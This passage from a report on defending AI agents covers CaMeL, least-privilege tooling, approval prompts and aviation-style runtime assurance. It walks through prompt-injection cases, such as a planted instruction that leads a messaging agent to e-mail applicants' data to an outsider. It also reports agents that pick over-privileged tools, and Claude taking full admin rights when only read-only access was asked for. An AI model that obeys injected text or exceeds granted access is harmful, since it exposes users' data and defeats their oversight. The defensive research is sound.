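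| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but without an attack it completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent. Under attack, it completed slightly more than the undefended agent, because the injections also disrupted that agent's work. The comparison is approximate because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results and used the published ones instead.

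Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own defence, the Sanitizer, uses a model to remove suspicious text from each tool's output. It is much simpler than CaMeL and did better on this benchmark, though the researchers warn that the benchmark's attacks are weak. The Sanitizer works only if its model detects the malicious text. CaMeL's fixed plan doesn't depend on detecting an attack, so it should hold up better against new ones.

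CaMeL also uses more computation. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that on the median task it needs about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text as an undefended agent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extended the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen and reported that it used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A rival design based on a system called Fides used 29.6 times as many tokens, because it called the planner again with the full history at every step.

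### Gaps in the guarantee, and repairs from 2026

CaMeL is designed for requests from a trusted person, but strangers write the e-mails in the refund inbox. The shop would have to use its own standing instruction as the request, and the privileged model would write a plan before seeing any e-mail. That plan could be the same for every e-mail, so the system would amount to a workflow written by a model. CaMeL is more useful when trusted people make varied requests, such as clerks who need a different report each day.

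Outside text can also influence which branch of a plan the system follows. If the plan pays customers who report damage, anyone can trigger a payment by reporting damage. Agents that operate screens have a related weakness. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* found that extra checks by other models could not reliably distinguish fake cookie banners from real ones without interfering with ordinary tasks.

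The guarantee can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, asked a system of three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants over Slack. One agent queried a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction, another coordinated the work and the third sent messages. The coordinating agent included the summary, which contained the planted instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted, so its planner added a step that e-mailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

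Their repair sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks for each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately and none with the repair. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's score may be due to the benchmark's choice of attacks, because in a large trial, attackers who adapted to their target had some success against every leading model tested.

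CaMeL also catches policy violations late, because its interpreter checks each tool call only when the plan reaches it. Suppose a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. A plan that omits the approval could run through a long investigation before the policy stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues instead check the plan before any tool runs. They convert it into a finite set of states and use a *model checker*, software that explores every route through those states, to look for violations. The model checker can verify that approval comes before disconnection, or that every ticket the plan opens eventually gets closed. If it finds a violation, it returns the route that led there so that the privileged model can repair the plan.

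This check is possible because CaMeL's restricted Python excludes open-ended loops. The checker treats the remaining loops as able to run any number of times, so it may reject a safe plan, but it does not miss violations that depend on how often a loop runs.

CaMeL's data tracking has a further weakness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that CaMeL labels a value when a step changes it. If a program skips a step because of a secret, the unchanged value also reveals something about the secret, but it carries no label. Information can also escape when ordinary software around the interpreter retries failed plans, because each refusal reveals a little about the data that led to it.

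Garby and colleagues built a small language in which every value carries a label and every operation passes the labels on. They proved in Lean that, roughly speaking, changing a secret cannot change the probabilities of any result that an outsider is allowed to see, apart from whether the program finishes. A similar guarantee covers untrusted inputs. The programmer has to write any exceptions explicitly, so an auditor can find them. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent using this language completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies turned off, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The proof covers how the labels spread, but people still have to choose the right labels and exceptions.

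### What the restriction costs

The most visible drawback is that the model completes fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system, which lets the model read each result before choosing the next step, completed 59 and still stopped most attacks. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

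Some of these losses come from planning in advance. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format. A fixed plan also can't adapt to what the agent finds. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* gives the example of an agent summarising a software issue that discovers the issue depends on another and decides to summarise both. The agent is acting on information from a web page, which is useful here but is also how prompt injection works. Better planners should lose fewer tasks to awkward code, but they still can't plan for information that is only discovered during the task.

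Someone also has to write the policies. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745. The right policy would let the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. The developer of a phone app can list in advance the permissions it needs, but nobody knows what an agent's task will be until the user types it.

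Published results can understate how much policies reduce the number of tasks CaMeL completes. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without policies, because any set they chose would have been arbitrary. Their results therefore show how well CaMeL protects the sequence of steps, but not how well it protects the data that passes through them. Garby and colleagues report that turning the policies on halves the number of banking tasks CaMeL completes. A deployer who needs both kinds of protection should test with its own policies on.

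The policies can also be hard to check. Because CaMeL's policies are Python functions, they have no equivalent of the tools that compare two sets of Cedar rules. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* calls for policy languages that support formal reasoning, so people can see how a new policy changes what an agent may do overall.

Restricted languages also tend to grow. PDF files can now contain JavaScript. Berners-Lee kept HTML from being a programming language, but Sassaman and colleagues note that while HTML4 was not Turing-complete, HTML5 combined with CSS, the language for styling Web pages, is. "Good protocol designers don't let their protocols grow up to be Turing-complete," they wrote, but designers face steady demand for new features, and each one may look harmless.

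The shop would face the same pressure to extend its four commands. Before adding a feature, it should confirm that its checker can still calculate what the shop needs to know, such as how much a program could pay out. A command for partial refunds passes this test. So does a loop over a fixed list of delayed orders, because the checker can add up the refunds before the program runs. A loop that keeps offering money until the customer is satisfied fails the test, because the total depends on the customer's replies.

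## Limiting the tools, permissions and steps of an agent that stays

When a task does need an agent, the deployer can still limit which tools the agent has, what its credentials allow, how long those credentials last and how much it can do before a person checks its work.

Agents often have more tools and permissions than a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. If its user logs in with a classic access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository (project folder) the user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. In one reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories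 and publish them. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix a build, which requires permission to change code. Permissions that a deployer sets once to cover every task are therefore too broad for any single task.

### Whether agents choose the weaker tool

A deployer who grants broad permissions relies on the agent to use the weakest tool that works. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do so. It calls a choice over-privileged if the agent picks a tool before ruling out a less privileged one that could also do the job. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and business. Each scenario offers three ordinary tools and three with higher privileges, and any of the six can complete the task alone. The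 ordinary tools can fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and the agent has five turns to retry, switch tools or stop.

Six of the 11 agents made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Over-privileged choices became more common after failures. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

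Most of the production systems surveyed in 2025 ran for ten steps or fewer before a person intervened, but a fixed step limit applies equally to smooth and failing runs. Two failed calls in a row may be a better signal for a person to step in, because they often come just before the agent tries something more powerful.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. One such method cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7% on a separate test, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. The benchmark guarantees that the weaker tools are sufficient. An agent that meets repeated errors in real work can't know that, so some escalation there would be reasonable. The rates measure a tendency under controlled conditions, not how often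 deployed agents misuse their permissions.

### Labelling tools with their privilege

An agent may choose the wrong tool because nobody has told it which tools are powerful. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October 2026. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. An ordinary tool does this through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications, while a riskier one writes directly to the database. The researchers labelled the first "write, cost 3/10" and the second "administer, cost 8/10".

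They compared five conditions: no signal, an instruction to follow least privilege, the labels, the instruction and labels together, and a control that labelled each tool with an irrelevant response time. The labels alone had their largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B, where they cut over-privileged choices by 19.3 percentage points:

| Condition (Qwen3.5-397B) | Risky tool before trying all ordinary ones | Risky tool at any point | Task completed without a risky tool |
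|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction and labels | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| Response-time labels | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |

The 19.3 points overstate the benefit, as the second column shows. With labels alone, the model usually tried all three ordinary tools once and then used a risky one anyway. The benchmark doesn't count escalation at that point as over-privileged, although every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. Combining the labels with the instruction to retry at the same privilege level avoided many more escalations. In some models, caution reduced task completion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated, but with no signal it completed only 19.9% of tasks, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped.

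Parkinson and colleagues call the labels a complement to enforcement. Access controls determine which tools an agent may use, but they don't identify which of those tools has the least authority. Labels supply that information, but the agent can ignore them, and an attacker who can edit a tool's description can falsify them. Even in the best condition in the table, the model used a risky tool in 39.3% of scenarios. If a single call to a risky tool could do serious damage, the deployer has to make that call impossible.

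### Hiding a tool until the task needs it

One way to limit an agent is to remove tools from the list it can choose from. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes risk-aware causal gating, in which software outside the model decides at each step which tools the model can see. The model sees a risky tool only if the task needs it next and the system has recorded the required authorisation.

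Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise Dana's e-mail about the budget. This requires only searching, reading and summarising, so the software hides the tools for sending and deleting mail. If the e-mail contains a hidden order to forward the whole thread to an outsider, the agent has no tool that can carry it out. If the user instead asks the agent to write and send Dana a reply, the software makes the sending tool visible at the last step, provided it has recorded a confirmed recipient. When an authorisation is missing, the software offers a trusted step that could establish it, such as asking the user. If no such step exists, it keeps the tool hidden and requests help.

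The software also prefers safer routes to the goal. It picks the route with the lowest

number of steps + λ × total risk

where a low-risk tool counts as 0, a medium-risk one as 1 and a high-risk one as 4. With λ set to 2, a single high-risk step scores 9, so the software would choose four low-risk steps, which score 4. With λ at 0.5, the high-risk step scores only 3 and wins. If nobody has authorised it, the software selects a route it then has to block. At that setting, the system failed half the tasks that required authorisation.

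The guarantee holds only if text that an attacker can influence never creates an authorisation. This is the same principle of no authority through data. If the body of an e-mail could mark its own recipient as confirmed, the hidden instruction could unlock the sending tool. In the shop, a warehouse scan could make the refund tool visible, but a customer's claim to have sent the parcel back could not. The surrounding software also has to reject calls to hidden tools, in case the model produces the right name by chance.

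Iyer and Babu first tested a simulated agent that obeys every injected order it can. Attacks always succeeded when the agent could see all the tools, succeeded 25% of the time when a filter showed only the tools needed next, and never succeeded with the gate. Seven language models produced the same 25% and 0%. The 0% follows from the design, and the identical 25% probably reflects the test, which forced models to pick a tool where possible when the filter left few to pick from. The more informative result is that all seven models still completed every task that required authorisation.

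The gate does not control how the agent uses a visible tool. Once the sending tool appears, a hidden line in Dana's message could still change the reply's wording or address. Iyer and Babu exclude such attacks from their guarantee, so the deployer needs a separate check on what the agent sends and to whom.

### The Rule of Two

A deployer without gating software can apply a coarser rule to the agent's permissions as a whole. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

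- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta describes an e-mail assistant with all three properties, so a spam message could make it forward private mail to an attacker, as in OWASP's example. Removing any one property prevents the attack. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without private data, or send only messages that go to trusted recipients or that a person has checked.

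An agent that handles the shop's refund inbox needs all three properties, because it reads strangers' messages, looks up customer records and pays refunds. Meta requires human approval or another reliable check for such agents. The rule is easy to apply at the design stage, but it covers only the worst consequences of prompt injection. A coding agent that reads nothing from outsiders satisfies the rule but could still delete a production database by mistake. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and cautions that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

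### What human approval catches

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But people who see many prompts for harmless commands tend to stop reading them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) offers stronger evidence. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers blocked it. That rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, but that doesn't explain why the rate fell as the session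 went on.

Anthropic was arguing for its own alternative, a model that reviews each action in the user's place. This reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had exceeded its user's authorisation, the reviewer missed 17%. It did catch Claude choosing a role with full administrative control of a real cloud account when the user had asked for read-only access to billing, which is the kind of behaviour ToolPrivBench measures. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

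The findings suggest asking people less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of them may want a different plan, but they evidently read the one they rejected. In the shop, a clerk could approve the agent's proposed settlement of a complaint, with the amount and the draft reply on one screen, and let the agent look things up without approval. The system can also bring in a person when a run goes badly. Claude Code, for example, returns to asking its user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

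### Permissions that expire

An agent that starts with narrow permissions has to keep asking for more, which makes it hard to reduce the number of prompts. Parkinson and colleagues propose *elastic least privilege*, an untested design, to ease this conflict. It draws on older schemes that charged employees a notional price for risky access.

Under the proposal, an agent has a small permanent set of permissions, the baseline. It can automatically borrow others from a larger set that its owner has approved, the envelope. The organisation's security team sets a ceiling, which forbids certain permissions and combinations outright, including the combination of all three properties in Meta's rule. Borrowed permissions expire, with suggested limits of 60 minutes for reading and 20 minutes for writing.

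Borrowed permissions also use up a budget that refills over time. Reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the price is

cost per minute = total power borrowed ÷ (1 − share of a forbidden combination already present)

Suppose the coding assistant has read public issues, which outsiders can write, so one of the three properties is present. Borrowing permission to read the project's code then uses 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3), or 1.5, units of budget a minute. Adding permission to change the public code brings in a second property and raises the total power to 4, so the rate rises to 4 ÷ (1 − 2/3), or 12 units a minute. Adding the third property would make the divisor zero, so no budget is large enough to allow it.

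The agent sees these prices before it acts, which should encourage it to diagnose a fault before asking to change anything. In the paper's worked example, an agent that diagnoses first spends 93 units on a build repair, whereas borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. In a second example, an injected instruction makes the agent borrow access to one private repository after another and then try to publish the code. The ceiling blocks the publication. The budget runs out after the agent has borrowed access to eight repositories, and the system then withdraws all eight permissions.

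The ceiling matters most here, because stolen data can leave in seconds, long before a budget runs out. It also accounts for what the agent has already read. An agent that has read private code can't publish anything in the same session, even after giving up access to that code, because its working text still contains it. This would also block some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner approved an exception.

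Parkinson and colleagues generated both examples with a short simulation, chose its settings to make the behaviour visible, and say that the examples are not empirical results. The guarantees also require every credential the agent can reach to pass through the system that issues the leases, which would be hard to ensure where tools store their own passwords. The October experiment on privilege labels covers one part of the idea. It found that showing agents a cost mostly delayed their use of risky tools, which is a reason for caution. It is not yet known whether leases and an enforced budget would do better.

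### Harmless permissions that combine

Limiting each agent separately can still leave a weakness in how agents work together. Parisel's *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* gives an example with two agents. The first requests the release of a restricted item, can submit evidence for the request, and can open the item once it is released. The second reads the evidence and records the decision. Neither agent can both approve the release and open the item, so a reviewer who checks them separately finds the usual division of duties. But the second agent relies on evidence that the first one writes. An attacker who takes over the first agent can obtain the item by submitting false evidence or evidence with a hidden instruction.

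The theory detects such loops by mapping who may influence whom. One agent may influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The theory flags any case where an agent can influence whoever approves its access.

It also scores how widely an agent's permissions spread across the organisation. Two resources score higher the further apart they are on the organisation chart, and sensitive resources can double the score. In the example, neither agent scores above 0.22, even counting what it can reach through the other. The limit for a single agent is 0.5, so both pass the individual test and the problem shows up only on the map.

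To keep the map manageable, the theory ignores influence below a chosen score. Two agents in the same small department can therefore form the same loop without it appearing on the map, because its score is too low. The shop could have this problem if one agent wrote the case notes and another used them to approve refunds. It could break the loop by having the approving agent read the warehouse scan directly instead of the notes. The map also leaves out timing and conditional approvals, so an alarm is a reason to review the arrangement but doesn't prove that an attack would work.

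### Who has to set the limits

No single organisation controls all of these limits. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) divide the work of least privilege among three groups:

- Agent developers should tie permissions to the current task instead of to the agent's lasting identity, and define which actions are always out of scope. They should also build in checks before each tool call and limits on how often an agent can call tools, so that attempts to gain more privilege come to light.
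- Deployers should adapt the permissions to their own setting, require fresh authorisation for anything out of scope, and avoid giving the agent excessive access to the machine it runs on.
- Cloud platforms should provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks.

Isolation has to cover both files and networks, because a compromised agent can use one to escape limits on the other. Whoever controls the product should enforce this isolation. That may be the developer of a finished service, but much of the responsibility passes to the deployer when the agent is open-source. Bengio and colleagues cite a warning from Huawei Cloud about OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the host machine with its user's permissions. An attacker who takes over the agent controls the whole machine.

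Bengio and colleagues describe least privilege as one of the clearest areas of agreement on managing the risks of agents. Guidance from Singapore, the United States and China is similar, though least privilege is not yet an enforceable regulation. The three sets of duties mostly concern one agent at a time. If the shop buys its complaints agent from one company and its refund agent from another, neither supplier can see how the agents' permissions combine, so the shop has to check that itself.

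## Putting a simple verified controller around a learned one: evidence from aviation

Permissions and tool limits restrict an agent before it acts. A deployer can also let a complex system run freely and have a simple, verified component take over when it nears a safety limit. Engineers call this *runtime assurance*. Aviation offers good evidence on how well it works, partly because aircraft engineers cannot rely on testing alone.

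### Why testing is not enough

Aviation authorities expect failures that would destroy an airliner to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to demonstrate such a rate by running the software and waiting for it to fail:

expected test time = mean time to failure × failures observed ÷ copies tested

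If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. A single copy would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take about 114 years on average to produce one failure. One failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the testing time enough. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extrapolated that trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. They also rejected having several teams write separate versions that vote, because the calculation for voting assumes that the versions fail independently,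 and no feasible experiment can confirm that at such low failure rates.

Engineers therefore have to argue from the design, which is practical only if the part the argument depends on is small. A neural network with thousands of trained parameters is a poor candidate for that part.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a way round this problem in 2001. His *Simplex* architecture has a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. At each check, the system works as follows:

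1. The high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The switch calculates the worst state the system could reach before the next check.
3. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the switch lets the command through.
4. Otherwise the switch puts the simple controller in charge. It may return control once the system is well within its limits.

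The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the simple controller would keep the system out of every unsafe state from then on. A system can be outside this region before anything has gone wrong. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h five metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time.

The switch has to act while the system is still inside the region. If it does so at every check, the system never reaches an unsafe state, and the proof does not depend on how the high-performance controller works. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation builds on the design, writes that the combined system keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the high-performance one.

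The idea also works for ordinary software. Suppose a fast new sorting program may contain bugs. A short checker can confirm that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the check fails, or the program takes too long, a slow but verified program sorts the input instead. The result is correct however bad the new program is. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarises Sha's conclusion that reliability depends less on diverse versions than on a simple, reliable core for the critical functions.

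### A braking example

Suppose a neural network drives a test car towards a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The simple controller can only brake, and it slows the car by 5 metres per second every second. The distance it needs is

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) = 400 ÷ 10 = 40 metres

The recoverable region contains every combination of speed and distance at which the car can stop before the wall. At 20 metres per second, the car has to be at least 40 metres away.

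But a switch that waited until the wall was 40 metres away would act too late. Suppose it checks every half second, and the network can speed the car up by 2 metres per second every second. Before the next check, the car could travel 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second, and it would then need 44.1 metres to stop. The switch therefore has to brake if the wall is closer than 54.35 metres. If it checked ten times a second, it could wait until the wall was 42.8 metres away.

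The network can still park close to the wall if it approaches slowly. At 1 metre per second, with checks every half second, the switch intervenes only within 1.15 metres of the wall.

The guarantee depends on the figures assumed in the proof, which is valid only for a dry track. On a wet track that halves the braking rate, a car that began to brake at 54 metres would hit the wall at about 11 metres per second.

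### Automatic takeover in the F-16

The US Air Force uses the same logic in the F-16 fighter, though the complex controller is a human pilot. Tight turns can drain blood from a pilot's brain, and pilots can lose track of which way is up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA.

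*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) describes how the system decides when to take control from the pilot. The system scans a stored map of the terrain ahead and reduces it to a profile of the highest point at each distance. It also predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, with a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb. Both the profile and the predicted path include a margin for error. When the path is about to touch the profile, the autopilot flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

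In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet while his instructor radioed him to recover. The aircraft rolled upright and climbed less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground.

The hardest part was to avoid interrupting pilots who were in control. Earlier systems only gave warnings, and in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) identified excessive nuisance warnings as their main limitation. An unconscious pilot also cannot respond to a warning. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm as their first requirement, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions last. This order makes sense because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and it cannot save anyone while it is off.

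To set the threshold, the developers asked test pilots to fly at terrain and pull up at the limit of their own comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*). The *nuisance budget* is the developers' term for the time between that limit and the last moment at which the strongest possible recovery would clear the ground. A takeover within this period can prevent a crash without annoying the pilot. Earlier efforts had used height above the ground, but a height that is safe in a shallow dive may be fatal in a steep one.

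Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL Concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Flight Testing* reports that on the final test flight the aircraft flew low enough to kick up dirt from the desert without a nuisance activation. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. By Butler and Finelli's standard this is very little evidence, since a system that failed once in 2,000 attempts would have about a 43% chance of producing the same record. But a recovery system can fail far more often than one time in a billion and still be useful, because it acts when a crash is otherwise almost certain. The design target was to prevent 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past. Unnecessary or faulty takeovers close to the ground, however, have to be extremely rare.

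The latest public count comes from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The head of its Israeli division said that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2 December 2026). An older page on the company's website gives the same numbers, so the count may be out of date. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the government's count as 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Both pilot counts exceed the 10 lives that the Air Force once expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service life.

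Neither count shows how many of these pilots might have recovered by themselves, or how many aircraft crashed with the system on board. Still, the air forces that know the system best are putting it in more aircraft. The F-35 has it, Israel is about to install it in its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will install it in two of its own jets. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively.

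### A standard for runtime assurance

The standards body ASTM published a general version of this design for drones in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The revised standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, uses ground collision avoidance as its first worked example. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped draft the revision, explain it in *ASTM F3269*.

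The standard adds to Sha's design an input manager that checks sensor data before the other safety components use it. A safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, and a switch then transfers control to one or more recovery functions that keep the aircraft safe. All these components must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed by itself. If a learned autopilot could destroy the aircraft, the components around it must meet the strictest requirements, even though the autopilot need not. The expensive engineering is still necessary, but it applies to a smaller and simpler piece of software.

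Designers then have to check that, in every condition in which the complex function will operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they have to build it or prohibit flight in those conditions. They also need to allow for delays, as in the braking example, and stop the system from switching rapidly between controllers.

One example in the standard is an autopilot that continues to learn in flight, backed up by a recovery function and then by the human pilot. Another is a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center. If the drone leaves its permitted area, the guard puts it in a safe state by terminating the flight before it can reach a populated place, which means the delivery fails.

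The standard also lets manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with little new paperwork. This is useful for AI systems, whose suppliers often replace models. But the guard has to control every route by which the complex function could cause harm. For example, a guard on the tools of Anthropic's incident-response agent would have had no reason to block the chat message through which the agent reached another system.

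### Verifying the network itself: ACAS Xu

Runtime assurance treats the learned controller as a black box. Researchers have also tried to prove properties of the network itself, most often with ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones that outputs whether and how sharply the aircraft should turn.

The collision avoidance system's designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of encounters and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the table. A later version used 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Together they need less than 3 megabytes.

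This saving goes against the rule of least power, because anyone can look up an entry in a table and see what the system will advise, whereas a network has to be run or analysed. Each of the 45 networks takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) introduced a way to check whether such a network obeys a rule for every input in a given range. Each network has 300 internal units, each of which outputs the larger of zero and its input. Once we know which units output zero, the calculation is linear and standard methods can solve it. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of zero and nonzero units, far too many to try. Reluplex leaves most units undecided and splits the problem into cases only when it has to. Unless it runs out of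 time, it either finds an input that breaks the rule or proves that none exists.

The researchers checked ten rules:

| Rule | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "no alert" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, unresolved for 4 |
| In the same situation, "no alert" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
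| If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "no alert" | 42 | Proved for all |
| If it is straight ahead and moving away more slowly than the drone, the advice is never "no alert" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Six further rules, each for a single network | 1 each | Four proved, one refuted, one unresolved |

The 35 refutations concern needless turns away from a distant aircraft, which are less serious than a missed alert would be. They still show that networks trained to copy a table can behave in ways their designers did not expect, in situations that simulated encounters might never cover.

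Later tools made such checks much faster. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang et al., 2018) reported an average speed-up of 200 times over Reluplex. Ruling out collisions was harder, because the rules cover single pieces of advice and a collision results from a sequence of them. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) combined network checks with a calculation of every path the aircraft could take, and proved some similar networks safe as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within assumed bounds.

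Bak and Tran (2022) obtained the opposite result for the early ACAS Xu networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They found encounters that ended in a collision even when they assumed perfect sensors, an immediate response to all advice and another aircraft that only flew straight. Years of correct proofs about individual decisions had not established the most important property, that the aircraft would stay apart.

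### What aviation rules allow in late 2026

The main standard for machine learning in aircraft is still a draft. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have worked on it jointly since 2019, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. They had planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December.

Aviation grades functions from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue of the standard will allow machine learning only up to level C, which excludes the two most critical levels. The model must have learned from labelled examples and must not change after deployment. This rules out reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Most AI agents would be ineligible,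 since their training usually includes reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans a separate report on that method for June 2027. The first issue also excludes security and human factors.

Regulators have also moved gradually. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them, leaving more autonomous ones for later. In November 2025 it proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes AI that is fixed before use from AI that continues to learn, and recommends starting with lower-risk uses.

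Manufacturers can also use F3269, which requires strong evidence about the guard but much less about the learned function. They still need a regulator's approval and must agree with the regulator on what the guard must protect.

### Which office and software tasks could have such a guard

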